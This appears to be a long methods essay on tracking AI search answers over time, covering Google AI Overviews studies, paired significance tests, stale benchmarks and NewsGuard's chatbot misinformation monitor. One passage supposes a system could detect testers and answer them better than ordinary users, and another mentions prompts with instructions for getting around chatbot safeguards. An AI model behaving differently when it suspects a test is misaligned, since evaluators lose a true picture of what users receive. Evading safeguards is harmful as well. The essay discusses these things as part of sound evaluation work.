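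The list is also fairly old. Aral and colleagues give dates only for the Trends keywords and the product list, which has 2024 in its name, but other researchers were already using the three largest datasets before 2020. Google says that people have asked longer, more complex questions since it launched Overviews. If so, the list has too few such questions.

Each query counts once in the average, however often people send it, so a website name that millions of people type every day has the same weight as a question that somebody asked once. Questions make up two-thirds of the list and bring up the most Overviews, so the average is probably well above the rate for ordinary use.

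The choice of queries affects the size of the rise as well. Suppose that 10% of searches were questions, 40% were statements and 50% were navigational. These shares are invented, but the rates for each style are the ones from the seven countries (the last two columns use unrounded figures):

| Mix of queries | 2024 | 2025 | Rise in points | 2025 rate divided by 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's list | 37% | 60% | 24 | 1.7 |
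| The invented mix | 13% | 33% | 20 | 2.5 |

With the invented mix, Overviews become two and a half times as common, although the rise in percentage points is smaller. A fixed list keeps the mix the same between waves, but the result still depends on the mix the researchers chose at the start.

### The case against an old, fixed list

Xu and colleagues, who sampled trending searches instead, had this study in mind when they criticized old, fixed query sets. Their objection is sound if the goal is to measure how often people see Overviews now, because the 67% figure is out of date and comes from an unusual set of queries.

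This objection is much weaker against the finding that Overviews became more common. The first wave included November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, so a sample of trending searches from those weeks would have included many political searches. Xu and colleagues found that Google shows fewer Overviews on such searches. If the second wave had used a new trending sample in September 2025, the rate could have risen simply because the election was over. Repeating the same queries rules out that explanation, whereas a new sample would need further adjustment to do so.

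The early date also helps in measuring growth, because nobody can now collect results from autumn 2024 with a better list of queries. Other researchers could extend the series by sending the same queries again, but they would need the list. Aral and colleagues promise to release it with all their results, but the data link in the latest version of the paper is still "TBD".

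## A fixed quiz before and after a model upgrade, and how question sets go stale

A higher activation rate means more people see AI answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers are right. To find out, a researcher needs questions with known answers.

The start-up Oumi ran such a test for The New York Times. It asked Google the same quiz questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions in AI Overviews, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The quiz was SimpleQA, a public test from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe it as 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with a single correct answer.

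Google's answers apparently became more accurate but harder to verify. The newspaper reported that 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to the Miami Herald's reprint of the article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

### From 4,326 questions to 158

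*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi ran the test. A program typed each question into Google, expanded the Overview, took a screenshot, converted it to text and saved the cited pages. If no Overview appeared, the program tried again several times, so the test can't measure how often Overviews appear. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared each answer with the official one, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim in the answer against the cited text.

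Oumi could use an answer only if all its citations pointed to specific passages and the program could find those passages. That left 1,609 questions in February. Only 158 questions, less than 4% of the quiz, produced usable answers in both waves:

| Result on the same 158 questions | October, Gemini 2 | February, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
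| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The newspaper's figures therefore come from different groups of questions. The 91% covers all 1,609 usable answers from February, while the rise from 89% to 94% covers the 158 matched questions. If the 85% likewise covers every usable answer from October, the two headline figures average over partly different questions, even though Oumi sent the same list twice. Some of the 6-point rise could then come from the different mix of questions.

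The 37% and 56% figures do come from the matched questions, but they are shares of all answers. The article describes them as shares of correct answers, which would be about 42% and 60%.

The upgrade to Gemini 3 is the obvious explanation for both changes, but edits to web pages could also have contributed. When Google answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986, one of its sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

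The fall in fully supported answers could also be due to answers making more claims, since an answer fails if even one of its claims lacks support. If the sources support 80% of claims, independently of each other, then 64% of answers with two claims pass but only 51% of answers with three. The February answers averaged about three claims. Webb gives no such figure for October, so it isn't clear whether Gemini 3 supported its claims less often or just made more of them.

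Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and Webb's post offers readers free credits for the platform. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but nobody else can repeat the grading exactly because HallOumi++ is not public. Oumi's staff checked HallOumi++'s judgments by hand on a sample of 25 accurate Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, though a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of several percent.

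### Six gains, or fifteen gains and nine losses

When two waves use the same questions, a researcher can see which answers changed as well as how the average moved. Suppose that accuracy on 100 questions rises from 85% to 91%. Two very different sets of results would produce that rise:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both waves | 85 | 76 |
| Wrong, then right (gains) | 6 | 15 |
| Right, then wrong (losses) | 0 | 9 |
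| Wrong in both waves | 9 | 0 |
| Net gain | 6 | 6 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The p-values come from a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of it for comparing language models. It works as follows:

1. Set aside the questions with the same result in both waves. They affect the level of accuracy but contain no information about which wave was better.
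2. Count the losses, b, and the gains, c.
3. If overall accuracy has not really changed, a question that flips is equally likely to flip either way, like a coin toss. Calculate how often b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as the actual results.

In case A, all six flips are gains. Six fair coins all land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. In case B, 24 fair coins split 15 to 9 or more unevenly about 31% of the time, so the rise could easily be chance. With many flips, researchers can use the approximation (b − c)² / (b + c), which exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time if nothing has changed.

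If a researcher ignored the pairing and treated the waves as two separate samples of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 percentage points in both cases. With pairing, it is 2.4 points in case A and 4.9 in case B. Most real comparisons are closer to case A, because a question that was easy in one wave is usually easy in the next. Kübler and colleagues give the example of a model with 50% accuracy where 10% of the results flip. Ignoring the pairing in that case would make the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is, which could hide a real decline.

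Webb doesn't report how many of the 158 answers flipped between correct and incorrect. The percentages imply that about eight more were correct in February. If there were eight gains and no losses, the p-value is 0.008. But the totals also allow 17 gains and 9 losses, which would make it 0.17. Readers therefore can't tell whether the matched questions show a real gain in accuracy. Every paired study should publish a two-by-two table of correct and incorrect answers before and after the change, so that readers can calculate the p-value.

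The decline in support is more certain. The number of correct, fully supported answers fell from 82 to 60. Even if each question's February and October results were independent, the p-value would be only about 0.02.

The losses also matter in themselves, because users notice when the system fails a question it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to open models, each of which raised average accuracy across several kinds of task. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more such losses when an update brought a smaller overall improvement.

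In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of the model Qwen the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. The newer version scored 2.8 points higher overall, but it was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It improved in physics, economics and psychology but declined in law, so the average would have misled someone upgrading for legal work.

McNemar's test assumes that questions flip independently, but many quizzes contain near-duplicates. SimpleQA, for example, has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. If Google started using a better source on Colombian towns, dozens of answers could flip at once, and the test would count them as separate pieces of evidence. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, a 2026 paper, has five related comparisons for each task, so it also counts how many whole tasks gained or lost.

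The other weakness is that answers can flip by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, also from 2026, includes a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven items although the model was the same. The test correctly finds no overall change (p = 1). A single flipped answer is therefore weak evidence that an upgrade broke or fixed anything.

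### Google's objection

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

Google is right that the quiz contains errors. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the quiz was faulty. In the Google paper *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates and corrected or dropped faulty questions, leaving 1,000. Google told Oumi that it preferred this version.

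Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. That is true, but partly because Haas and colleagues removed some of the easiest questions to keep the quiz hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score had risen from 54.0 to 58.4 as they fixed conflicting sources and allowed small deviations in numerical answers. Removing the easy questions brought it back down to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original. The similar totals therefore don't show that the faulty answers were harmless. These scores also come from models without web search, whereas AI Overviews depend on it.

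Errors in the answer key affect the level much more than the trend. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will score about 97%. A score of 85% then corresponds to a true accuracy of about 87.6%, and 91% to about 93.8%. Correcting for these errors raises the level by almost 3 points, but the change between waves only goes from 6 points to 6.2. In a paired comparison, a question with a faulty official answer will usually be marked wrong both times, so it won't affect the measured change. The errors would distort the trend only if the newer system had become more or less likely to repeat them.

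The objection that the questions are unrepresentative is more serious, and Webb doesn't really answer it. OpenAI's trainers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. As The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out, the failure rate on such questions is naturally higher, and OpenAI designed the quiz to be taken without internet access. Ordinary searches also include shopping, health advice and questions with no single answer. Neither 85% nor 91% therefore estimates how often AI Overviews are right for the public.

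This undermines the article's most striking claim, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 50 million. But the calculation applies a trivia quiz's error rate to all searches, most of which don't produce an Overview. If Overviews appeared in 13.7% of searches, the rate Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, the estimate would be about 7 million an hour, still using the quiz's error rate.

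Even with this objection, the rise in accuracy, if it is real, shows that Google got better at answering obscure factual questions between October and February. Repeating the quiz can't show whether Google improved less on easy questions, where there were fewer errors to fix, or even got worse at giving medical advice. The results also go out of date quickly. Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

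### How a question set goes stale

A fixed query set goes stale when it loses relevance or validity as usage, the world or the product changes. SimpleQA was about a year old when Oumi first used it.

The most familiar way a question set goes stale is that people start to search for other things. The Times's article describes how Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google in late 2025 when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. SimpleQA can't contain that question, because OpenAI required every question to be answerable by the end of 2023. Some newer tests at least begin with current interests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions chosen to reflect what many users wanted to know, though these will also go out of date.

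The correct answers can also change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests. Between 24% and 64% of the official answers were out of date by July 2025. One test from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. On 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that the old key marked as wrong. The exact shares are uncertain because the automatic lookup was right only about 90% of the time. Outdated keys can produce a false decline, because a system loses points for giving current answers. SimpleQA's questions are worded to avoid this. For example, they ask about a character's partner in a particular season of a TV show instead of the current one.

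A quiz can become useless as models improve. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models may search the web. The score on Oumi's matched questions had already reached 94%, and with about 3% of the official answers wrong, there was little room left to measure further progress. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests and found that 29 could hardly distinguish the best models anymore. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error to get R, and then calculate exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is within the noise. The count of 29 is higher because they cautiously treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep huge tests from dominating. SimpleQA, for example, would count as 66 questions.

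A high score may also mean that the system has seen the quiz. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI found that scores on it increasingly reflected whether models had trained on the software projects from which the tasks came. A search engine could find a published quiz and its answers on the web without any training. Keeping the questions secret may help, but Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference between public and private tests. This is weak evidence, because they had only four private tests.

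Even with new questions, the system may detect that it is being tested and respond differently. When Oumi's program used a standard browser-control tool, Google detected the automated traffic and showed a captcha, so Oumi switched to a tool that hides the signs of automation. A captcha is easy to notice, but if a system gave suspected testers better or shorter answers, the results would look normal without reflecting what users see. A chatbot could also detect a test from the questions themselves, since few people ask for the founding dates of several Colombian towns in a row.

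The product can also expand to searches that the question set doesn't cover. In March 2025, Google expanded Overviews for coding, math and image searches. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, so it can't measure the quality of Overviews on those searches. Aral and colleagues' list includes some coding queries but no image searches.

The last problem comes from how researchers choose the queries. Suppose 1,000 queries each bring up an Overview half the time. A researcher sends each query once and keeps the roughly 500 that brought one up, so the activation rate in the first wave is 100%. In the second wave, only about 250 of those will bring up an Overview, even if Google has changed nothing. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to be less extreme the next time.

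Cacioli saw a similar pattern in exam answers. Among questions that the older Qwen version rarely got right, 83% improved reliably and none got worse. Among those it nearly always got right, 81% changed reliably, mostly for the worse. Chance is not the only cause, because a score near zero can hardly fall and Cacioli excluded questions that stayed at zero or at ten out of ten. Still, the results show that a set made up only of successes or only of failures would be misleading.

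Each of these problems has its own symptoms, and a researcher can check for most of them with a small number of extra queries:

| Problem | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People search for other things | Many current searches have no counterpart in the set | Compare the set's topics and query lengths with a fresh sample in every wave |
| Correct answers change | Several systems give the same "wrong" answer and cite recent pages | Look up the answers again, and score each wave by what was true at the time |
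| Scores reach the maximum | The score stops rising, and most remaining errors are faults in the answer key | Read the remaining errors by hand, and add harder questions |
| The system has seen the questions | It does better on the published questions than on new ones of the same kind | Write a matching set of new questions, and look for the quiz among the cited pages |
| The system recognizes the tester | Captchas, missing answers or replies that mention a test | Have people send some of the queries by hand, and reword others to look like ordinary searches |
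| The feature spreads to new query types | A broad sample brings up AI answers on types that the set lacks | Measure activation separately for each type in a broad sample |
| The researcher chose queries because the feature appeared | The rate drops sharply after the first wave and then levels off | Repeat the first wave on the same day, and keep the queries that brought up no AI answer |

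## New trending searches every day for 40 days

Drawing new queries for every wave avoids many of these problems because the queries are always current. Xu and colleagues ran a new wave every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026. Each day, their crawler exported Google's list of trending US searches for each of 19 topics and entered every search into Google. Of the 55,393 searches over the 40 days, 7,583 (13.7%) brought up an AI Overview.

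The researchers used trending searches to avoid old, fixed lists and to get a "diverse, naturalistic query sample", meaning searches that people had recently made in their own words. With this design, researchers don't have to decide which topics matter, and another team can apply the same rule in another country or year. The sample also included searches about events during the study, such as the launch of Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon.

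### What the trending list contains

Xu and colleagues call trending searches a useful proxy for real-world search behavior but concede that the list may underrepresent rarer and less urgent searches. According to Google's *Explore the searches that are Trending now*, the list shows searches that have recently surged and that relate to a news story. Google doesn't intend it as a cross-section of searches, and a search that millions of people make every day at a steady rate doesn't qualify.

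Just over half of the sample was about sport. The college basketball tournament probably contributed, but sport usually dominates lists of trending searches. For *GoogleTrendArchive*, Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) saved these lists for 125 countries over more than a year and classified the 50 biggest trends in 20 of those countries. Sport made up 50% to 80% of those trends in most of the 20 countries.

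These are some of the 19 topics in the sample:

| Topic | Searches | Share of sample | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 28,446 | 51.4% | 9.8% |
| Entertainment | 8,251 | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Business and finance | 3,360 | 6.1% | 26.2% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Science | 1,560 | 2.8% | 39.9% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 2.1% | 46.1% |
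| Health | 278 | 0.5% | 26.6% |
| All 19 topics | 55,393 | 100% | 13.7% |

Without sport, the overall rate would have been 17.8%. The mix also means the study measures sport very precisely and health poorly. With only 278 health searches, the 26.6% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, even if all the searches are treated as independent.

The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, as Xu and colleagues point out. But the rate for sport, where Google has no obvious reason for caution, is almost the same as the rate for law and government. The wording of the searches may partly explain the low rates. Overviews appeared for only 3.4% of two-word searches, compared with 10.0% of single-word searches and 13.0% of three-word searches. Many two-word searches are probably people's names. If trending political searches are mostly politicians' names,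 their rate could be low even without a special rule for politics. Comparing political and other searches of the same length and form would help test this.

Questions also differ from each other. Overviews appeared for 84.3% of those beginning with "how" and 39.8% of those beginning with "did".

The list also includes many versions of the same search. In an example from Urman and colleagues, Google grouped "man united", "man utd", "manchester united" and nine other searches into one trend for a soccer match in November 2024. The average US trend in their archive contains 2.7 searches. At that rate, the 32,608 different queries that Xu and colleagues sent would belong to only about 12,000 trends. Google is likely to treat versions of the same search similarly, so the 55,393 searches provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated searches would.

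Repeating the study later is difficult because Google keeps the list for only seven days and can change how the list is compiled. In 2024, Google introduced a forecasting engine that detects ten times as many emerging trends, according to its *3 Trending Now updates to help you keep up with the latest*. A researcher who took "all trending searches" before and after that update would have drawn from two very different lists, so the activation rate could have changed even if Google treated every query exactly as before.

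### Spikes on days of major events

The daily activation rate did not rise or fall steadily over the 40 days, but it spiked around major events, reaching 22.3% and 32.1% on two such days.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people's exposure to AI Overviews is concentrated around big public events. That is true of these searches whatever caused the spikes. But the spikes could be a composition effect, meaning that the mix of trending searches changed on those days, so they don't establish that Google became more willing to show Overviews.

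The following example uses the study's activation rates and an invented mix of searches for the day of a space launch:

| Topic | Activation rate | Share of the whole sample | Share on the invented day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 9.8% | 51.4% | 32% |
| Science | 39.9% | 2.8% | 34% |
| Everything else | 16.5% | 45.8% | 34% |
| Overall activation rate | | 13.7% | 22.3% |

The overall rate rises to 22.3% although no topic's own rate has changed.

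Fixed category weights would show whether this is what happened. Let a_c(d) be the activation rate for topic c on day d, and let W_c be that topic's share of the searches over all 40 days. The adjusted rate for the day is

A(d) = Σ W_c · a_c(d)

where the sum runs over the topics. Because the weights are the same every day, a surge of science searches can't raise A(d) unless the rate within some topic also rises. On the invented day, A(d) is 13.7%, so the spike disappears. If the adjusted rate on the real day were still close to 22%, the mix of topics could not be the explanation.

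Topics alone probably don't explain the 32.1%. If only science searches had increased, they would have had to make up about 71% of that day's total. On a day of average size, that is almost 1,000 searches, or nearly two-thirds of all the science searches in the study. An increase in questions could more easily have produced the 32.1%. Questions were 7.6% of the whole sample, and at the usual rates (64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other searches), they would have had to make up 41% of that day's searches. People ask many questions about scheduled events, such as when they start and where to watch them.

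The weights should therefore combine topic with question form, and ideally with length, but this quickly produces groups that are too small. The sample has only 45 searches about pets and animals, so some groups would have no searches on some days, and therefore no rate to weight. A researcher would have to merge the smaller topics before weighting.

### The same queries kept coming back

Although Xu and colleagues drew a new list every day, many queries appeared on it more than once. An appendix to their paper counts them:

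| When the query appeared | Different queries | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 21,605 (66.3%) | 21,605 |
| More than once, but on a single day | 3,038 (9.3%) | 6,155 |
| On two or more days | 7,965 (24.4%) | 27,633 |

Repeats within a day arose mainly because Google listed the same query under several topics. The queries in the last row appeared on more than one date, about three on average, and account for half of all the searches. These almost 8,000 queries form an unplanned panel within the rolling sample, the social science term for a group observed repeatedly.

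Recurring queries also affect the average. In the 13.7% figure, a query that trended on ten days counts ten times. When Xu and colleagues weighted each distinct query equally, the activation rate rose to 16.0%. If the rate within each group doesn't depend on how often a query appeared, the two averages imply that recurring queries brought up an Overview only about 9% of the time, compared with 18% for the others. Neither average accounts for how many people made each search. Weighting by search volume would be rough, because Google reports it only in broad steps and for a whole trend.

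The panel makes it possible to compare the same query on different dates. The researchers paired each appearance of a query with its next appearance on a later date, which gave 17,867 pairs. In 95.9% of the pairs, the query produced an Overview both times or neither time.

The 95.9% agreement between dates makes Overviews look more stable than they are, because most of these queries had no Overview on either date. If Overviews appear 9% of the time, two unrelated searches will agree with probability 0.09² + 0.91², or about 84%. With an activation rate between 9% and 14%, 11% to 16% of pairs would have an Overview on at least one date. The 4.1% of pairs that disagreed would make up between a quarter and just over a third of those.

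When an Overview did appear on both dates, its sources were usually different. The researchers measured this with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages that two lists share by the number of different pages on either list:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average was 0.157, which corresponds to slightly more than two shared pages when each Overview cites eight, the typical number in the study. Two such Overviews with two pages in common cite 14 different pages in total, so they score 2/14, or 0.14. Only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same set.

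*Don't Measure Once* (2026), which tracked several AI search products from January to March 2026, found a higher average similarity of about 0.35 between consecutive days. Its interpretation that roughly 65% of sources change overnight overstates the turnover, because two lists of eight pages with a similarity of 0.35 share about four pages, or half of each list.

Trending searches would be expected to score lower because news sites publish new stories about the same event every day, and the measure counts a new page from the same site as a different source. Some of the pairs were also more than a day apart. The published comparison covers only searches on different dates, so it is unclear how much of the turnover was due to chance. Comparing the 4,918 same-day repeats in the sample would show how much the sources vary within a day.

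The unplanned panel also can't replace a planned one, because a query returns only when interest in it surges again. The data therefore don't include what Google displays once the news has passed. Urman and colleagues found that the same trend can appear in consecutive daily lists, so some "recurring" queries belong to a single burst of interest. The panel still offers a second test of the spikes. If the queries that appeared on both an event day and an ordinary day had the same activation rate on both, the spike must have come from the other queries.

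### Are the sources better or worse than ordinary results?

In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cited more credible sites than the ordinary results did, and wrote that this directly contradicted Aral and colleagues' finding. They scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure called PC1, which combines several expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters gets 1.00, The New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41.

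A later version compares the Overview's sources with different parts of the results page:

| Ordinary results in the comparison | Average score, Overview sources | Average score, ordinary results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First 3 links | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First 5 links | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First 10 links | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

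(The Overview average varies slightly because each row includes only searches with at least one rated site on both sides.)

The Overviews' advantage comes from the less credible results lower on the page. First pages in this study averaged about 32 links, half of which led to social media, video sites and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the Overviews' sources. The first few results were at least as credible as the Overviews' sources. The later version therefore concludes that Overview sources are not consistently more credible.

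The choice of rating alone can't explain the disagreement. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. When Xu and colleagues applied its factuality ratings to their own data, the Overviews still scored 0.106 higher than the whole page.

The size of the Overviews' lead depends heavily on which sites a rating covers, however. To compare PC1 with other measures, the researchers kept only the sites that both covered. The Overviews' lead in PC1 was 0.133 on the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check also rates, but below 0.01 on the sites covered by either of two other measures, one of which put the ordinary results very slightly ahead. The most likely reason is that these two measures leave out the social platforms, and Overviews and ordinary results are almost equally credible on the remaining sites.

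The two studies also differ in most other respects:

| | Fixed list (Aral and colleagues) | Trending searches (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Autumn 2024 and August to November 2025, combined | March and April 2026 |
| Location | 243 countries, with under 1% of searches from the US | Virginia |
| Queries | Mostly questions from older datasets | News-related searches, half of them about sport |
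| Measure | Share of sites with a high credibility rating | Average score from 0 to 1 |
| Overview sources with a rating | 19% | 60% |
| Weighting | Every query in every country counts equally | Every link, or in the later version every search, counts equally |

Location is probably not the whole explanation either. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran their main searches in December 2025 as if from New Jersey. They found Overviews were less likely than ordinary results to cite popular, government and educational websites. They also found less credible sources in Google's AI answers on sensitive subjects such as politics.

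The three studies can't establish that Google improved its sources during the winter, though their results in date order could suggest it, because the queries and the methods of comparison also changed. The gap between Overviews and ordinary results is also a flawed measure of progress. If Google puts more social media posts on the first page, the Overviews will look better by comparison even if they cite the same sites as before.

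More credible sources would not necessarily mean better answers. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. Overviews with more credible sources did hardly any better (correlation 0.045). The 11% is probably too high, because the researchers couldn't read social media sources and some pages changed before the researchers saved them. If the unread social media pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5%.

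Part of the disagreement could be resolved without new searches. If both teams scored their saved results with the same ratings and compared Overviews with the same number of top links, the measure and the weighting would no longer differ, but the dates and queries still would. To separate the effects of dates and queries, someone would have to send the old list again from the US on the same days as a new trending sample. Comparing the new results for the old list with the saved US results from 2025 would show what had changed for the same queries, and comparing them with the trending sample would show how much depends on the choice of queries.

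## New false claims every month: NewsGuard's chatbot monitor

A rolling sample can test accuracy as well as activation, but someone then has to determine the right answers to the new questions in every wave. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, can do this because its journalists already keep a catalog of false claims spreading online. It began testing the leading chatbots against the catalog in July 2024, monthly at first and quarterly by 2026.

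For each wave of its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard takes ten false claims about politics, health, international affairs or companies and writes three prompts about each. In the first, an "innocent user" asks neutrally about the claim. In the second, a leading prompt, the user assumes the claim is true and asks for details. In the third, a "malign actor" tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Each chatbot therefore answers 30 prompts, and a panel of ten chatbots produces 300 answers.

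NewsGuard's analysts count an answer as a debunk if it refutes the false claim, and as a non-response if the chatbot says it can't answer or lacks the context to judge. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if it also urges caution. The combined failure rate includes both misinformation and non-responses.

The mix of prompts strongly affects the results. About 70% of the falsehoods in the September 2024 audit came from the malign-actor prompts, according to VOA's *'Garbage in, garbage out'*. The chatbots gave about 54 false answers that month, so they repeated the false claim for roughly 38% of the malign-actor prompts and 8% of the others. NewsGuard defends the hostile prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that propagandists use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test them, but propagandists surely ask far fewer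 than a third of all news questions, so the overall rate doesn't estimate what ordinary users see. The mix stays the same from month to month, so it shouldn't create a trend by itself.

### Twice as many falsehoods, but fewer failures

In August 2025, the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, compared with 18% a year earlier. The company announced this as NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). But non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same year, so the combined failure rate went down, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release:

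| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Combined failure rate | 49% | 35% |
| Falsehoods as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated falsehoods more often, but their combined rate of falsehoods and non-answers fell, and both calculations are correct. The falsehood rate is more useful to someone worried about people being misled, because a user who gets no answer can still look elsewhere. The combined rate measures how often a chatbot fails to correct a falsehood, but it counts "I don't know" the same as a false answer. It also seems to penalize a chatbot that refuses to write propaganda but doesn't explain why the claim is false, though many people would consider that response acceptable.

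NewsGuard attributes the change to chatbots gaining live web search. They used to decline many news questions, and now they answer from whatever they find, including propaganda sites. The non-response rate fell by 31 percentage points, while the rate of false answers rose by 17 and the rate of debunks by 14. If the chatbots had handled all other prompts as before, they would have been wrong on 55% of the prompts they once declined. That would be plausible if they had declined the hardest ones. But the August 2025 prompts covered ten claims that differed from the earlier ones, so the figures can't confirm it.

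### Difficult months

The combined failure rate also changed a lot within a single summer. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reported a rate of 40% in June 2025. A month later it was 25%, a bigger drop than the one between the two Augusts.

In June, false claims about the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers spread before reliable reports were available. July may have had fewer such events, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which did not conclude that chatbots had improved so much in a month.

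One of the June claims was that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it six days after it first appeared, and six repeated it. The airline had denied the story, but The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both published it. NewsGuard rates those outlets 75 and 100 out of 100, so even a chatbot that favored reputable sources could have repeated the claim.

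The difficulty of the claims is therefore a confounder, because it changes from month to month along with the chatbots and affects the same score. NewsGuard tested no claim in both June and July, so nobody can calculate how the outcome for a given claim changed. Weighting by topic can help with trending searches but would probably not help much here, because two claims about the same war can differ greatly in how much reliable reporting a chatbot can find.

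Another rolling sample shows how much the choice of questions can matter. For two weeks in February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 150 new multiple-choice questions a day about that day's BBC news. The best systems got more than 90% right, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). For four days, they also gave four leading models versions of the American and Canadian questions with one false detail added. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, a bigger change than most product updates would cause.

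### Ten claims or 300 answers?

NewsGuard's percentages are less precise than 300 answers a month would suggest, because different chatbots' answers about the same claim tend to be similar. Statisticians call this clustering. It happens here because all the chatbots draw on the same web. If one chatbot can't find a reliable report about a rumor, the next one probably can't either, so its answer adds little new information about how chatbots handle rumors in general.

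Suppose that ten chatbots answer three prompts about each of ten claims, and that their failure rates on the ten claims are 0, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 60, 60 and 80%. The average is 35%, and the standard deviation, a measure of their spread, is 25 percentage points. If NewsGuard had happened to choose a claim with a 0% failure rate in place of the one with 80%, the month's result would have been 27%.

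With k claims whose failure rates have a standard deviation s, the standard error of the monthly average is

SE = s / √k = 25 / √10 ≈ 8 points

For the difference between two months with different claims, it is

√(8² + 8²) ≈ 11 points

If all 300 answers were independent, the monthly standard error would be less than 3 points. An error of 8 points corresponds to about 36 independent answers, so the effective sample size is much closer to the number of claims than to the number of answers. Adding prompts or chatbots would hardly help, because even with thousands of answers about each claim, the error would still be about 7.5 points. To halve the error, NewsGuard would need 40 claims a month. It might need more if several claims concern the same war, since those are not independent.

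These errors matter if the question is how chatbots handle new falsehoods in general. Someone who only wants to know how the chatbots handled that month's ten claims can ignore the differences between claims.

In this illustration, two months have to differ by about 22 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 15-point fall from June to July is smaller than that, and so are both August-to-August changes.

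The 25 points are an assumption, but the monitor's own history suggests that they are realistic. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* appeared for July, August, September, October, November and December 2024. This table adds the three summer months of 2025:

| Month | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 59% |
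| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
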